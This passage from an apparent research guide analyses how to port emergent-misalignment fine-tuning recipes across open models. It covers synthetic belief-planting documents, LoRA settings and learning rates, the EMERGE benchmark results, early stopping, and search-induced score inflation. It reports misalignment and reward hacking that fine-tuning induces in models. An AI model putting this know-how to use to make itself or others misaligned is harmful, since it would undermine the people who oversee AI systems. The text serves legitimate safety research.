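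**Names in synthetic documents.** Some recipes train on invented articles, memos or forum posts that present a claim as fact, for example that a company plans to retrain its assistant to obey every request. The names in these documents, like those in test scenarios, have to match the new model, because documents about OpenAI and GPT-4o would teach Qwen about a competitor instead of itself.

The recipe should therefore store the documents as templates, with slots for the model, the developer and anything that depends on them, such as the company's location or the names of its executives. Before training, the team fills in a table with the value of each slot for each model. The team does not rewrite the documents for a particular model, and it makes the same substitutions in the control documents.

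The model's family name is probably safer to use than its full name, provided every model gets one. Most of a model's pretraining text is older than the model, so Qwen3.8 may have seen a great deal about "Qwen" and almost nothing about "Qwen3.8". Before training, the team can ask each model who it is and who made it to check whether it recognises the name. After training, they can ask about the claim to check that the model has learned it and applies it to itself. Another run, with an invented company and assistant, would show how much of the effect depends on the model recognising itself in the documents.

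**Data written by a different model family.** Most of these datasets contain text written by a language model, and GPT-4o may learn more easily than Qwen from answers that GPT-4o wrote. Text can also carry traits that no reader would notice in it. Askin and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model learned to prefer owls from number sequences written by a model with that preference. In their own experiments, misalignment passed from a teacher model to a student through harmless-looking data. But teacher and student began as the same model, so these experiments don't show how much would pass between families. The number sequences from section 1, which misaligned GPT-4o but not Qwen, are consistent with a family effect, but they are only one case.

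The training text should stay fixed across models, because the recipe would teach something different if each model wrote its own examples. Before training, a team can measure each starting model's loss on the harmful and the harmless answers. A much lower loss for one model suggests that the text already resembles what that model would write. In that case, the team can repeat the training with a second version of the dataset, written by an author unrelated to any of the models, and check whether the models' ranking changes.

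**Published data in a newer model's training set.** A recipe that has been public for a year may be in the next model's pretraining data, along with papers that describe what it does. It isn't obvious whether this would weaken or strengthen the recipe's effect. The developer might have trained the model to resist it, but in Askin and colleagues' artificial tasks, more misaligned examples in pretraining made misalignment spread further from a hard task.

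The newest models tested by Domingues and colleagues give mixed evidence about contamination. The thirteen datasets come from papers that appeared by July 2025, and three of the eight models came out later. Two of those three, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least of all eight, which could be a sign of contamination, but the third, Ministral-3-14B, changed most. Qwen3.8-27B may also have changed little because the adapters missed most of its token mixing.

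A team can check for contamination by generating new examples with the original procedure and comparing the model's loss on them with its loss on the published ones. If the published examples have a clearly lower loss in the new model but not in an older one, the new model was probably trained on them. Training both models on the new examples would then give a fairer comparison. New examples wouldn't help if the developer had trained the model to resist the whole type of attack, but that resistance would be a real property of the model.

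**Examples that a provider rejects.** Companies that offer fine-tuning may screen the data first. If a provider removes 500 of 6,000 examples, those are probably the most blatant, and the model trained there gets a smaller and milder dataset than the other models. *Alignment Forecasting* reduces this risk by using an AI monitor to keep only harmful answers that it judged a safety reviewer would not flag, but such a recipe can only teach subtle harm. Providers can also block test questions, which is why the benchmark has no harmful compliance results for some models.

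Before any training begins, the team should find out which examples each provider rejects and remove them, along with their harmless counterparts, from every model's data. Older models that have already been trained on the full set need to be retrained on the reduced set. If a provider refuses the whole file, the result for that model is missing, and a result from a milder dataset used only for that model can't replace it.

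## Using one training configuration for every model

The simplest way to port a recipe is to train every model with the same settings. Domingues and colleagues at ETH Zürich did this for EMERGE, their benchmark of emergent misalignment. They trained each of eight open models once on each of thirteen harmful datasets, and trained a control for each of the 104 runs. One model barely changed, and the shared settings make it hard to tell why.

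### EMERGE's design

Every run by Domingues and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, batches of about 16,384 tokens, one pass through the data and a seed of 0. The LoRA adapters were applied to all attention and MLP projections, with rank 32, rank-stabilised scaling and α = 64, a value taken from Betley and colleagues. Domingues and colleagues used only one seed and one LoRA configuration because trying several on all 104 combinations would have needed much more computing time.

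The test items cover eight behaviours: toxic content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. Before testing a model, Domingues and colleagues remove every item on a subject that appears in its training data, because bad behaviour the model was trained on, such as giving bad financial advice, isn't emergent. This removes few items for most training datasets, but the sycophancy and hallucination datasets cover so many subjects that only about half the items remain.

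EMERGE also chose its models by a rule, which makes it harder to pick models that give a convenient result. It took the most recent dense, instruction-tuned open model with 4 to 70 billion parameters, as of September 2026, from each of four families in which earlier work had produced emergent misalignment: Qwen3.8-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-4-31B and Ministral-3-14B. It then added two older Qwen models and two older Gemma models to cover more sizes. Because of the 70-billion limit, EMERGE's finding of no clear relation to size doesn't cover the two open models in which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect, both of which have more than 200 billion parameters.

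A dense model sends every token through the same MLP in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many MLPs per layer, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. An adapter on an expert therefore learns from only some of the tokens, so the same settings train it differently from an adapter on a dense MLP. Domingues and colleagues excluded mixture-of-experts models because the two kinds of adapter are hard to compare. As a result, the Meta and Mistral models they used are less capable than those companies' flagships. Similar reasoning could have excluded Qwen3.8-27B, which is dense but mixes information between tokens in an unusual way.

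### The results

Susceptibility in this table is the increase in misaligned answers divided by the largest possible increase, averaged over behaviours and datasets. The last two columns use the same scale for models trained directly on the behaviour being measured.

| Model | Susceptibility | Capability, points | Coherent answers, points | Hallucination after hallucination training | Sycophancy after sycophancy training |
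|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 | 0.995 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 | 0.974 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 | 0.831 | 0.455 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 | 0.479 | 0.832 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 | 0.672 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 | 0.930 | 0.535 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
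| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

Ministral-3-14B has by far the highest susceptibility score, but training also damaged it. It lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of science, maths and instruction-following, and its share of coherent answers fell by 23 points. Domingues and colleagues warn that part of its score may reflect lost ability. The damage probably doesn't explain the whole score, because Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much capability and Qwen3-8B lost more coherence, and both score much lower. To check, a team could retrain Ministral at a learning rate low enough to keep its capability loss under five points. If its susceptibility falls to about 0.3 and it still learns the narrow task, the shared settings were probably too strong for it.

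The order of the four models between 0.197 and 0.236 is less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest. Domingues and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling the test items 300 times. The intervals for Qwen3-32B (0.192 to 0.202) and Gemma-3-4B (0.210 to 0.223) don't overlap, but they cover only uncertainty about the test items. They don't include the variation from training the models again with another seed, as Domingues and colleagues acknowledge.

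Suppose a new seed typically changed a model's score on one dataset by 0.05, an invented figure because the real one can't be estimated from one seed. The model's average over thirteen datasets would change by about 0.05/√13, or 0.014, and the gap between two models by about 0.02, which is as large as the gap between Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-4B. This calculation treats the thirteen runs as independent, although a model's runs all start from the same adapter values if they share a seed. Running two more seeds for these four models on three datasets would take 24 harmful runs, a modest addition to the study's 208 runs.

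### Which differences the shared settings can explain

Domingues and colleagues argue that using a single procedure lets them attribute differences in misalignment to the training intervention instead of the experimental setup. How far this is true depends on which runs you compare.

The case for using one training configuration is strongest when comparing a harmful run with its matched control. It mostly holds when comparing two datasets on the same model, though one pass means different amounts of training because the datasets range from 4,681 to about 13,000 examples.

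If two models receive the same intervention, the intervention can't explain why they differ, and the same settings may suit one model better than the other. EMERGE ranks models under the same procedure, so its ranking may partly reflect how well that procedure suits each model.

The last two columns of the table suggest that the settings did not suit all the models equally. Hallucination training raised hallucination by 0.479 to 0.995 in six models but barely raised it in Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. Sycophancy training produced the same split. These two models also have the lowest susceptibility. As Domingues and colleagues point out, a model can't be expected to generalise a behaviour it hasn't learned.

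This is a rough check because only 23 hallucination questions and 71 sycophancy questions remained after those on training subjects were removed. The remaining questions also cover only subjects not used in training, so a model could have learned to hallucinate about history, for example, without hallucinating on these questions.

Among the other six models, better learning doesn't go with higher susceptibility in any simple way. Qwen3-32B has the second-highest average across the two columns but the lowest susceptibility of the six. That could be a real difference in how far misbehaviour spreads, and a matched-learning comparison would be a good test.

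Comparisons within a family and generation are probably the fairest in the table, because those models have similar architectures. Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B are almost level, and Qwen3-8B is slightly above Qwen3-32B.

### Identical numbers, different training

EMERGE's rank and α give s = 2 under the usual scaling rule, but about 11.3 under the rank-stabilised rule it uses (see section 1). Both rules are meant to let researchers change the rank without re-tuning everything else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that without scaling, a higher rank would change the model's weights more, and the learning rate would need re-tuning each time. But in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023), Kalajdzievski found that a higher rank hardly improves the training loss under the usual rule. His analysis of very large ranks shows that the adapter stays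 stable as the rank grows only if the scaling divides by √r, as the rank-stabilised rule does. Domingues and colleagues say they chose this rule to make results comparable across ranks. But all their runs have the same rank, so the rule only makes the adapter's multiplier 5.7 times as large as under the usual rule.

Scaling also affects how to read a learning rate. The matrix B normally starts at zero, and AdamW initially moves each of its entries by roughly the learning rate η at every full-rate update. The change to the layer, s·BA, therefore grows at first in proportion to s × η. EMERGE used s = 11.3 and η = 10⁻⁵, which gives a product of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. A team that trained at 2 × 10⁻⁴ (Costa and Vicente's rate) with s = 2 would have a product of 4 × 10⁻⁴, only about 3.5 times EMERGE's, even though its learning rate is twenty times higher.

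The product is only a rough guide to the strength of training. *Learning Rate Matters* cites theoretical work suggesting that tuning the scaling factor is equivalent to tuning the learning rate. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) argues instead that raising α is a more stable way to speed up training than raising the learning rate. Anyone porting a recipe should therefore report η and s separately, along with the rank, α and the scaling rule.

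The same written setting can also produce different batch sizes. EMERGE sets the number of examples per update by dividing a budget of 16,384 tokens by the average length of a dataset's examples, so each update covers a similar amount of text for every dataset. With 6,000 examples averaging 300 tokens, a batch holds 54 examples and one pass takes 112 updates. If another model's tokenizer turns the same text into 15% more tokens, and the software measures length with that tokenizer, a batch holds 47 examples and one pass takes 128 updates.

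Such a difference is too small to explain a result like Qwen3.8-27B's, but the team can easily avoid it by measuring the average length once, with one reference tokenizer, and using the resulting number of examples per batch for every model.

### Why Qwen3.8-27B barely changed

The average misaligned rate of Qwen3.8-27B was 13.5% before training and 13.7% afterwards. Its capability, coherence and refusal rate also barely changed. Domingues and colleagues report that its adapters had converged and were active during testing, which makes it unlikely that they tested the original model by mistake. Convergence is weaker evidence that the model learned anything, because the training loss can level off at a high value, especially on a schedule like EMERGE's, where the learning rate shrinks towards the end of the run.

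The model's architecture is the most obvious difference from the other seven. Qwen's model card describes a block of four layers that repeats sixteen times. Three of the four use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens, and the fourth uses attention, which can access each earlier token directly. Every layer also has an MLP. EMERGE's adapters therefore reached the MLP in every layer, but reached the part that combines information across tokens in only a quarter of the layers, so the same configuration was a different intervention in this model.

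**The adapters may have been in the wrong place.** Domingues and colleagues suggest this, and there is some independent support. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026), which studies adapter placement in hybrid models like this one, builds on earlier experiments that disabled attention and its alternative (Gated DeltaNet or a similar mechanism) one at a time. Both proved essential, but the alternative did most of the language modelling.

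The adapters still covered a large part of the model. They had about 138 million trainable parameters in the MLPs and about 20 million in the attention layers, based on the dimensions on Qwen's model card and assuming the usual three weight matrices per MLP. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. They used a different model, so their result isn't conclusive, but it makes it less plausible that missing adapters alone could reduce the effect to almost zero.

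**The model may have had too little training.** *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* argues that learning rates typical of full fine-tuning are too low for LoRA under the usual scaling. It recommends a much larger α, about 45 times the common default of α = r at rank 32. EMERGE's multiplier, s, is 11.3, compared with 1 under that default, so its training was weak by this standard. However, a sweep cited in *Learning Rate Matters* found that s = 2 worked best, which would make 11.3 more than enough.

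Six other models learned with the same settings, so the settings can't be too weak in general. They could still be too weak for Qwen3.8-27B, since models differ in how much a given weight change shifts their answers. Gemma-4-31B also learned little from the hallucination and sycophancy data, and Domingues and colleagues report no gap in its adapters. That counts somewhat against adapter placement as the explanation for both models. But training did affect Gemma-4-31B, whose rate of deceptive answers rose by an average of 12 percentage points across the thirteen datasets, from a starting rate of 70%.

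**The model may be resistant.** It may learn the narrow task without carrying the misbehaviour over to other subjects, or it may be hard to teach the task at all. Only the first is resistance to emergent misalignment in particular. Being hard to teach with one training configuration offers little protection against an attacker who can try others.

### The runs that would separate these explanations

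The easiest test needs no new training. Domingues and colleagues already have an adapter trained on incorrect financial advice, so they could ask the model with that adapter new questions about finance. If it gives bad advice, it has learned the task, and weak training or misplaced adapters can't easily explain why the misbehaviour didn't spread.

If it gives good advice, two new runs on the same data would help. One keeps the adapters where they were and raises the learning rate to 10⁻⁴. The other keeps the rate at 10⁻⁵ and adds adapters to the Gated DeltaNet layers. Both need matched controls. The three explanations predict different results:

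| Test on Qwen3.8-27B | Misbehaviour doesn't spread | Too little training | Adapters in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing adapters | has learned the task | hasn't learned it | hasn't learned it |
| Higher learning rate | learns it, with little misalignment elsewhere | learns it | learns little |
| Adapters on Gated DeltaNet too | learns it, with little misalignment elsewhere | learns little | learns it |

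If neither change works alone, another run should combine them, since the model may need both. If the model still doesn't learn, it is hard to teach with LoRA, and full fine-tuning would be the next step. If adding adapters works, the reason could be their location or the larger number of trainable parameters. To separate these explanations, another run could put the same number of extra parameters into the MLPs instead, with s held at 11.3.

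Once the model has learned the task, a misaligned rate on other subjects close to the control's would be good evidence of resistance. A clear rise would mean that the original 0.001 mostly reflected the setup.

A team could also test adapter placement in reverse by retraining Qwen3-32B with adapters on all its MLPs but only a quarter of its attention layers. If susceptibility stayed near 0.197, missing attention adapters would be a less likely explanation for the Qwen3.8-27B result. This test is less direct because attention and Gated DeltaNet layers may serve different functions.

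Until someone does these runs, a leaderboard shouldn't rank Qwen3.8-27B as the most resistant of the eight. It would be more accurate to list its score separately, with a note that the model showed no sign of having learned the behaviours it was trained on.

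## Re-tuning learning rate and training length for each model

Qwen3.8-27B might have learned its narrow tasks if the learning rate had been higher than EMERGE's 10⁻⁵. A team that raises the rate for one model needs a rule for how far to raise it, because the rate can greatly affect how much emergent misalignment appears. Schreiber and Goldstein removed about three quarters of GPT-4o's emergent misalignment by lowering its learning rate.

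### How far training moves a model

AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η per update (see section 4). If T updates all push a weight in the same direction, the weight ends up about η × T from where it started. If the updates push in random directions, they partly cancel and the distance is closer to η × √T. Real training falls somewhere in between.

A learning rate therefore means little without the number of updates. At the same learning rate, a pass of 1,500 updates would move the weights 6 to 35 times as far as Schreiber and Goldstein's pass of 43, if the updates cancelled out to the same extent in both. The actual difference is probably smaller, because their larger batches make the updates less noisy and so less likely to cancel out.

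The learning rate schedule matters too, because the updates add up to half as much when the rate falls linearly from η to zero as when it stays at η. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tries to prevent emergent misalignment by penalising changes to selected features inside the model. Its one-epoch runs started at 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ with linear decay, and its longer runs used a constant 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ so that the first epoch would move the model about as far. With continued training, misalignment eventually came back despite the penalty, so a model that looks well protected after one epoch may not be after several.

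One reason to lower the learning rate for larger models is that their layers are usually wider. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs, so when there are more inputs, the same small change to every weight can change the output more. In LoRA, this applies to only one of the two added matrices. A takes the layer's full input, but B takes only the r numbers that A outputs, however wide the layer is. The best learning rate for LoRA may therefore fall less steeply with model size than the best rate for full fine-tuning.

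The comparison also has to include the adapter's scaling. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 adapter at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and with rank-32 adapters on all target modules at 10⁻⁵. These rates differ by a factor of two, but α was 256 for the single adapter and 64 for the others. Under the usual scaling, s = α/r, that makes s 256 and 2 respectively, so s × η differs by a factor of 256. The single adapter changes far fewer weights and probably needs the extra strength.

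### Four rules for choosing the settings

| Rule | Extra training for each model | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | none | the formula doesn't fit this model or this data |
| Lowest loss on ordinary data | one run per learning rate tried | the model still doesn't learn the narrow task |
| Set level of narrow-task learning | a few runs on the harmful data | several settings reach the level but give different misalignment |
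| Strongest misalignment | every setting tried, on harmful and control data | the winning score is partly luck |

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives a scaling formula for LoRA learning rates. As an invented example, suppose such a formula sets the rate to 10⁻⁴ × (4,096/d)ᵃ, where d is the model's width. For a model with a width of 16,384, the rate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ if a = 1, but 10⁻⁴ if a = 0. The exponent a has to come from experiments on particular models and data, and the formula may be wrong for a model with a different architecture.

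Setting the learning rate by formula takes no extra compute and gives the team no chance to steer the result. However, a formula only works with the LoRA scaling it was designed for, so a rate chosen for the usual scaling would be too high under the rank-stabilised rule. The team also still has to measure narrow-task learning after training, because a formula can't show whether a model failed to learn.

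**Loss on ordinary data.** *Alignment Forecasting* tunes training for its open models using their loss on ordinary data (see section 2). The search takes several runs per model, but none of them produces a misaligned model.

The best learning rate for ordinary data may be too low for a model organism. An instruction-tuned model already writes answers much like those in an ordinary chat dataset, so it needs to change little to fit them. Insecure code or dangerous medical advice may require a bigger change. The matched control's data is probably better for the learning-rate search than general chat data, because it has the same prompts as the harmful data and answers of similar length. Several rates will often give almost the same loss, so the team also needs a rule for ties, such as taking the lowest rate whose loss is within the noise of the best.

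**A set level of learning.** This is the rule for matched-learning comparisons. The target L* has to be an absolute level, such as insecure code in 90% of answers to new requests. Schreiber and Goldstein measure progress differently, as a share of the change each model eventually makes:

task progress = (initial code security − current code security) / (initial code security − final code security) × 100

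This measure works well for following one model through training, but matching two models on it wouldn't match how much they had learned. A model whose secure answers fall from 90% to 10% and one whose secure answers fall from 90% to 60% both finish with 100% progress, although the second has learned much less.

Comparing complete runs is safer than stopping one partway through its schedule, as section 2 explained, but a checkpoint can still help the team decide how long the complete run should be. Suppose a run of 100 updates with linear decay to zero reaches L* at update 40. Because the rate is highest at the start, the run has already used 1 − 0.6² = 64% of its total learning rate, summed over all 100 updates. A new 40-update run with the same starting rate and its own decay to zero would use only 40% of that total and would probably fall short of L*. A 64-update run would use 64%, so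 it is a better first guess.

Another option is to leave the levels unmatched and divide by them. In their artificial tasks, Askin and colleagues divided the misaligned rate on other tasks by the rate on the trained task. For a hard task, this ratio rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as they put more misaligned examples into pretraining, so better learning of the task doesn't fully explain the wider spread. Dividing works well if misalignment on other tasks grows in proportion to learning. If it appears only after the model has nearly mastered the trained task, an undertrained model will have a ratio near zero however susceptible it is.

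The rule for equal-search comparisons is to select for the strongest effect. TamperBench, a benchmark of how well models resist tampering, uses equal search but caps how much capability the model may lose.

### *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*

Schreiber and Goldstein count a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code version is significantly more misaligned than its secure-code version. Five of their twelve open models met this criterion on at least one of two random seeds. The gaps in this table are differences in mean alignment score (on a scale of 0 to 10). A positive gap means the insecure-code model is more misaligned.

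| Model | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 | Task learned before misalignment became significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 93.3% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 96.6% and 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 | 100% |

Of the twelve models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect on both seeds. Three showed it on one seed and six on neither. The remaining model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no effect on seed 100 and has no result for seed 200. The main results table includes it among the models that never showed the effect, for a total of seven, while the paper's text gives six.

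A port with only one seed could easily have reached a different conclusion about three of these models. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 on one seed and had twice the gap on the other. On seed 200, insecure code left Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct significantly more aligned than secure code did (a gap of −0.37, p = 0.038), a reversal that the classification doesn't show. With 23 tests, we would expect about one result below 0.05 by chance, so this reversal may be due to chance, but the same caution applies to a positive gap with a similar p-value.

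A significant result also doesn't always mean a larger effect. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a gap of 1.34 on seed 100, larger than either of Qwen3-235B's gaps, but only Qwen3-235B's were significant. DeepSeek's scores must have been noisier or fewer. A port should report the gap for each seed and its uncertainty, not only whether it was significant.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o replication, 7.5% of the insecure-code model's answers to the original eight questions were misaligned, compared with the 20% that Betley and colleagues reported. The effect is still clear, since the rate for the secure-code model was 0.2%, but its size can differ by a factor of more than two between groups using the same model.

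### Does misalignment come after the task?

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task at the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the task by that checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from overtraining and that early stopping can prevent it.

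This method may put the onset too late. It works backwards from the end of training and picks the latest checkpoint at which the insecure and secure versions did not differ significantly (p ≥ 0.05). A small gap can exist without being significant, and if one late checkpoint happens to fall short of significance, every checkpoint before it counts as safe too. A weak effect will also seem to start later than a strong one, even if both began at the same time. The results fit this pattern. DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the largest gaps, had its last safe checkpoint at step 8 of 40 on both seeds, while Qwen3-30B-Base, which had the smallest significant gap, had its last at step 32.

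Even so, the delay in DeepSeek-V3.1 seems real. It had nearly mastered insecure code by step 8, and most of its misalignment appeared later. If a team had been porting the recipe to this model, stopping once it had learned 95% of the task instead of completing the epoch could have led them to publish the opposite result.

Early stopping is much less effective on medical data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same twelve models on reckless medical advice, all twelve became significantly misaligned, on average after 38.6% of the fall in training loss. No model could keep 90% of its training progress and avoid misalignment. They suggest this is because the medical data is closer in meaning to the test questions, which ask about harm and safety. The 93% figure for insecure code therefore shouldn't be used as a general stopping rule.

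Stopping early may also hide misalignment without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 45% misaligned answers, closer to its secure-code version (36%) than to its fully trained version (74%). The early-stopped Qwen3-235B, however, gave 43–48% under three such prompts, close to its fully trained version (52–53%) and far above its secure-code version (21–27%). So two models that look equally well behaved at an early checkpoint may have learned quite different things.

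### GPT-4o at a lower learning rate

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model, so Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't choose a checkpoint for GPT-4o. They tried splitting the data and training on one part after another, but small parts produced no measurable change and large ones skipped over the transition. Instead, they lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, while the gap between the insecure and secure versions fell 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56.

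This is useful as a safety measure, but it is a problem for comparisons between models that learned the narrow task equally well. Two versions of GPT-4o wrote insecure code almost equally well, but one had more than four times the misalignment gap of the other. If a team trained GPT-4o at the default learning rate and a new model at a much lower one, the two could match on the narrow task and still differ widely in misalignment because of the learning rate.

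To choose among the settings that reach L*, a team could fix the same number of passes for every model and take the lowest learning rate that reaches L* within those passes. It should also publish a second result at, say, three times the chosen rate. If the models rank the same in both results, the comparison doesn't depend much on the rule. If the ranking changes, readers can't tell from either result alone which model is more susceptible.

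### Could the link with size come from the learning rates?

Across the twelve open models and GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between the number of parameters and the size of the misalignment gap (p = 0.012). On medical data the correlation was 0.90. They chose the learning rates using what they call established scaling heuristics, but they didn't name the heuristics or publish the rates. If the heuristics depend on model size, then size and learning rate changed together, and the correlation can't separate their effects.

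The direction of the bias is also unknown. If the heuristics gave larger models lower learning rates, and lower rates reduce misalignment as they did in GPT-4o, the true correlation with size could be higher than 0.67. If the rates stayed nearly constant while wider layers amplified each update, larger models would have been trained more strongly, which could explain some or all of the correlation. A rate can also suit one model family better than another. The only two open models with a consistent effect come from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which include every open model in the study above 200 billion parameters.

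The learning rate could have a large effect here. Lowering it for GPT-4o reduced the gap by 1.82 points, about as much as the average gap in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which is the second largest among the open models. GPT-4o's place in the correlation is also uncertain because its learning rate came from OpenAI's default and its size, 200 billion parameters, is an outside estimate.

The higher correlation on medical data doesn't settle the question if the same heuristics were used to choose those learning rates. Schreiber and Goldstein say their correlation depends on models above 200 billion parameters and might come from the largest few. EMERGE used one learning rate throughout but tested no models of that size, so the cause of the effect in very large models is still unknown.

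A direct test would use three or four models of very different sizes from one family. The team would train each on insecure and secure code at four learning rates, with at least two seeds, and plot misalignment against narrow-task learning. If the larger models are more misaligned at every level of narrow-task learning, the learning-rate rule can't easily explain the link between size and misalignment. If the curves overlap, the rule probably explains most of that link.

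### Longer training doesn't have one effect

Turner and colleagues needed three epochs for Gemma models, while Betley and colleagues found that more epochs did not help. Both results can hold because a model that has barely started to learn will benefit from another pass over the data, while one that already fits the data closely has little left to learn from it. Using the same number of epochs for every model therefore makes little sense.

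Training loss may be a better guide, at least within one model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared training loss with scores on unrelated questions and found that in most cases, misalignment grew as the loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules (29, according to the conference abstract), some falling smoothly and others cycling up and down. No schedule reached a similar or lower loss with clearly better alignment.

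This seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein, who found checkpoints that had learned the task and were still aligned. The choice of data could explain the conflict. Financial advice resembles medical advice more than code, and Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment came early with medical advice. The measure of learning could matter too. The share of insecure answers can't rise above 100%, but the loss can keep falling as the model becomes more confident in those answers. A model may write insecure code nearly every time at both step 8 and step 40, but with quite different losses. Teams should therefore record both the share of insecure answers and the loss.

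Loss per token is harder to compare between models because their tokenizers differ. A team can instead divide each answer's total loss by its number of characters. This corrects for the difference in tokenizers, but the text may still resemble one model's earlier training data more than another's.

Africa and Mani (2026) say in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that they gave their 70-billion-parameter models a lower learning rate and more epochs than their smaller models to ensure stable convergence. They built model organisms from seven open models, then trained them to be more consistent with their own answers to see whether this reduced the misbehaviour. The paper lists the settings for emergent misalignment twice, and the two lists are inconsistent.

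| Where the settings appear | Models of 7–20 billion parameters | Models of 70 billion parameters | Rate × epochs, larger models relative to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the model organisms | 2 epochs at 10⁻⁵ | 7 epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.75 to 17.5 times |
| Table of training settings | 3 epochs at 10⁻⁴ | 20 epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 times |

On either version, the extra epochs more than offset any reduction in the rate, so the larger models had more training in total, which could affect the paper's findings about scale. Consistency training reduced emergent misalignment in all ten runs at 70 billion parameters, by an average of 22.2 percentage points, and in 61% of runs on smaller models. But reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, increased by an average of 23 points in the large models. The difference could come from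 size, from how thoroughly each model had learned to misbehave before consistency training began, or from chance, since the large models had only one seed.

Africa and Mani exclude runs in which the first stage of training failed to produce misalignment. This makes sense for their question, because those runs have no misbehaviour for consistency training to change. In a study of susceptibility, the same exclusion would remove the evidence of resistance. A port of the recipe should keep every run that learned the narrow task, however low its misalignment.

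### Why the best of twenty settings looks worse than it is

Searching for the strongest effect produces a score that is too high, even if the researchers are careful and the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 10% of the time at every setting, so that the settings make no difference at all. The team tries 20 settings and samples 100 answers at each. The standard deviation of each measured rate is

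√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03,

or three percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best setting is therefore expected to read about 10 + 1.87 × 3 = 15.6%. The exact binomial calculation gives slightly more, 15.9%. If the team reported this as the model's misaligned rate, more than a third of it would be luck.

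Inflation can still differ between models when the number of settings is the same. Suppose a second model also has a true rate of 10%, but fine-tuning makes most of its answers incoherent, leaving only 25 of each 100 to score. Its measured rates are twice as noisy, and the highest of 20 would be about 22% on average. The second model would look more susceptible than the first because fine-tuning damaged it more. Searches should therefore aim for the same number of scored answers, not just the same number of samples.

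Sampling more answers to the same questions solves only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one had the lower loss but the better alignment score. On the original 24 questions (the well-known eight in three formats), the largest difference in alignment score within such a pair was 16 to 17 points on a scale of 100, even though they had sampled each question 100 times. On sets of 200 or more questions, it was only about 1.5 to 4 points. With 2,400 answers, sampling noise can't explain a difference of 16 points, so the runs probably did differ on those 24 questions, but the difference didn't extend to questions in general. A search that uses a small test set can therefore pick a setting that does worst only on those particular questions.

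The final test needs new questions as well as new answers, so the team should divide the test questions into two sets before the search, one for choosing the setting and one for the reported result. It should also retrain the winning configuration with at least two new seeds, because the original run may have been unusually misaligned in a way that testing it on new questions would not reveal. The reported result is the average of the new runs on the held-out questions. It will usually be lower than the search result, and the team should publish both.

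The control needs the same search. Suppose the true misaligned rate is 10% after harmful training and 2% after control training, a gap of 8 points. If the team searches 20 settings for the harmful run and trains the control once, the expected gap is 15.9 − 2 = 13.9 points. If it also searches 20 settings for the control, the control's expected best result is about 5.0%, and the gap falls to 10.9 points. This comparison is fairer, but the gap is still too large because the higher rate is noisier, so picking the best result inflates it more. Only measuring on the new questions and seeds brings the expected gap back to 8 points.

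The search over controls can also show whether harmless data alone causes a great deal of misalignment at some settings. A team could miss this if it ran a control only at the settings chosen in the search on harmful data. For the final result, though, the team should retrain the control at those chosen settings.

### Reinforcement learning

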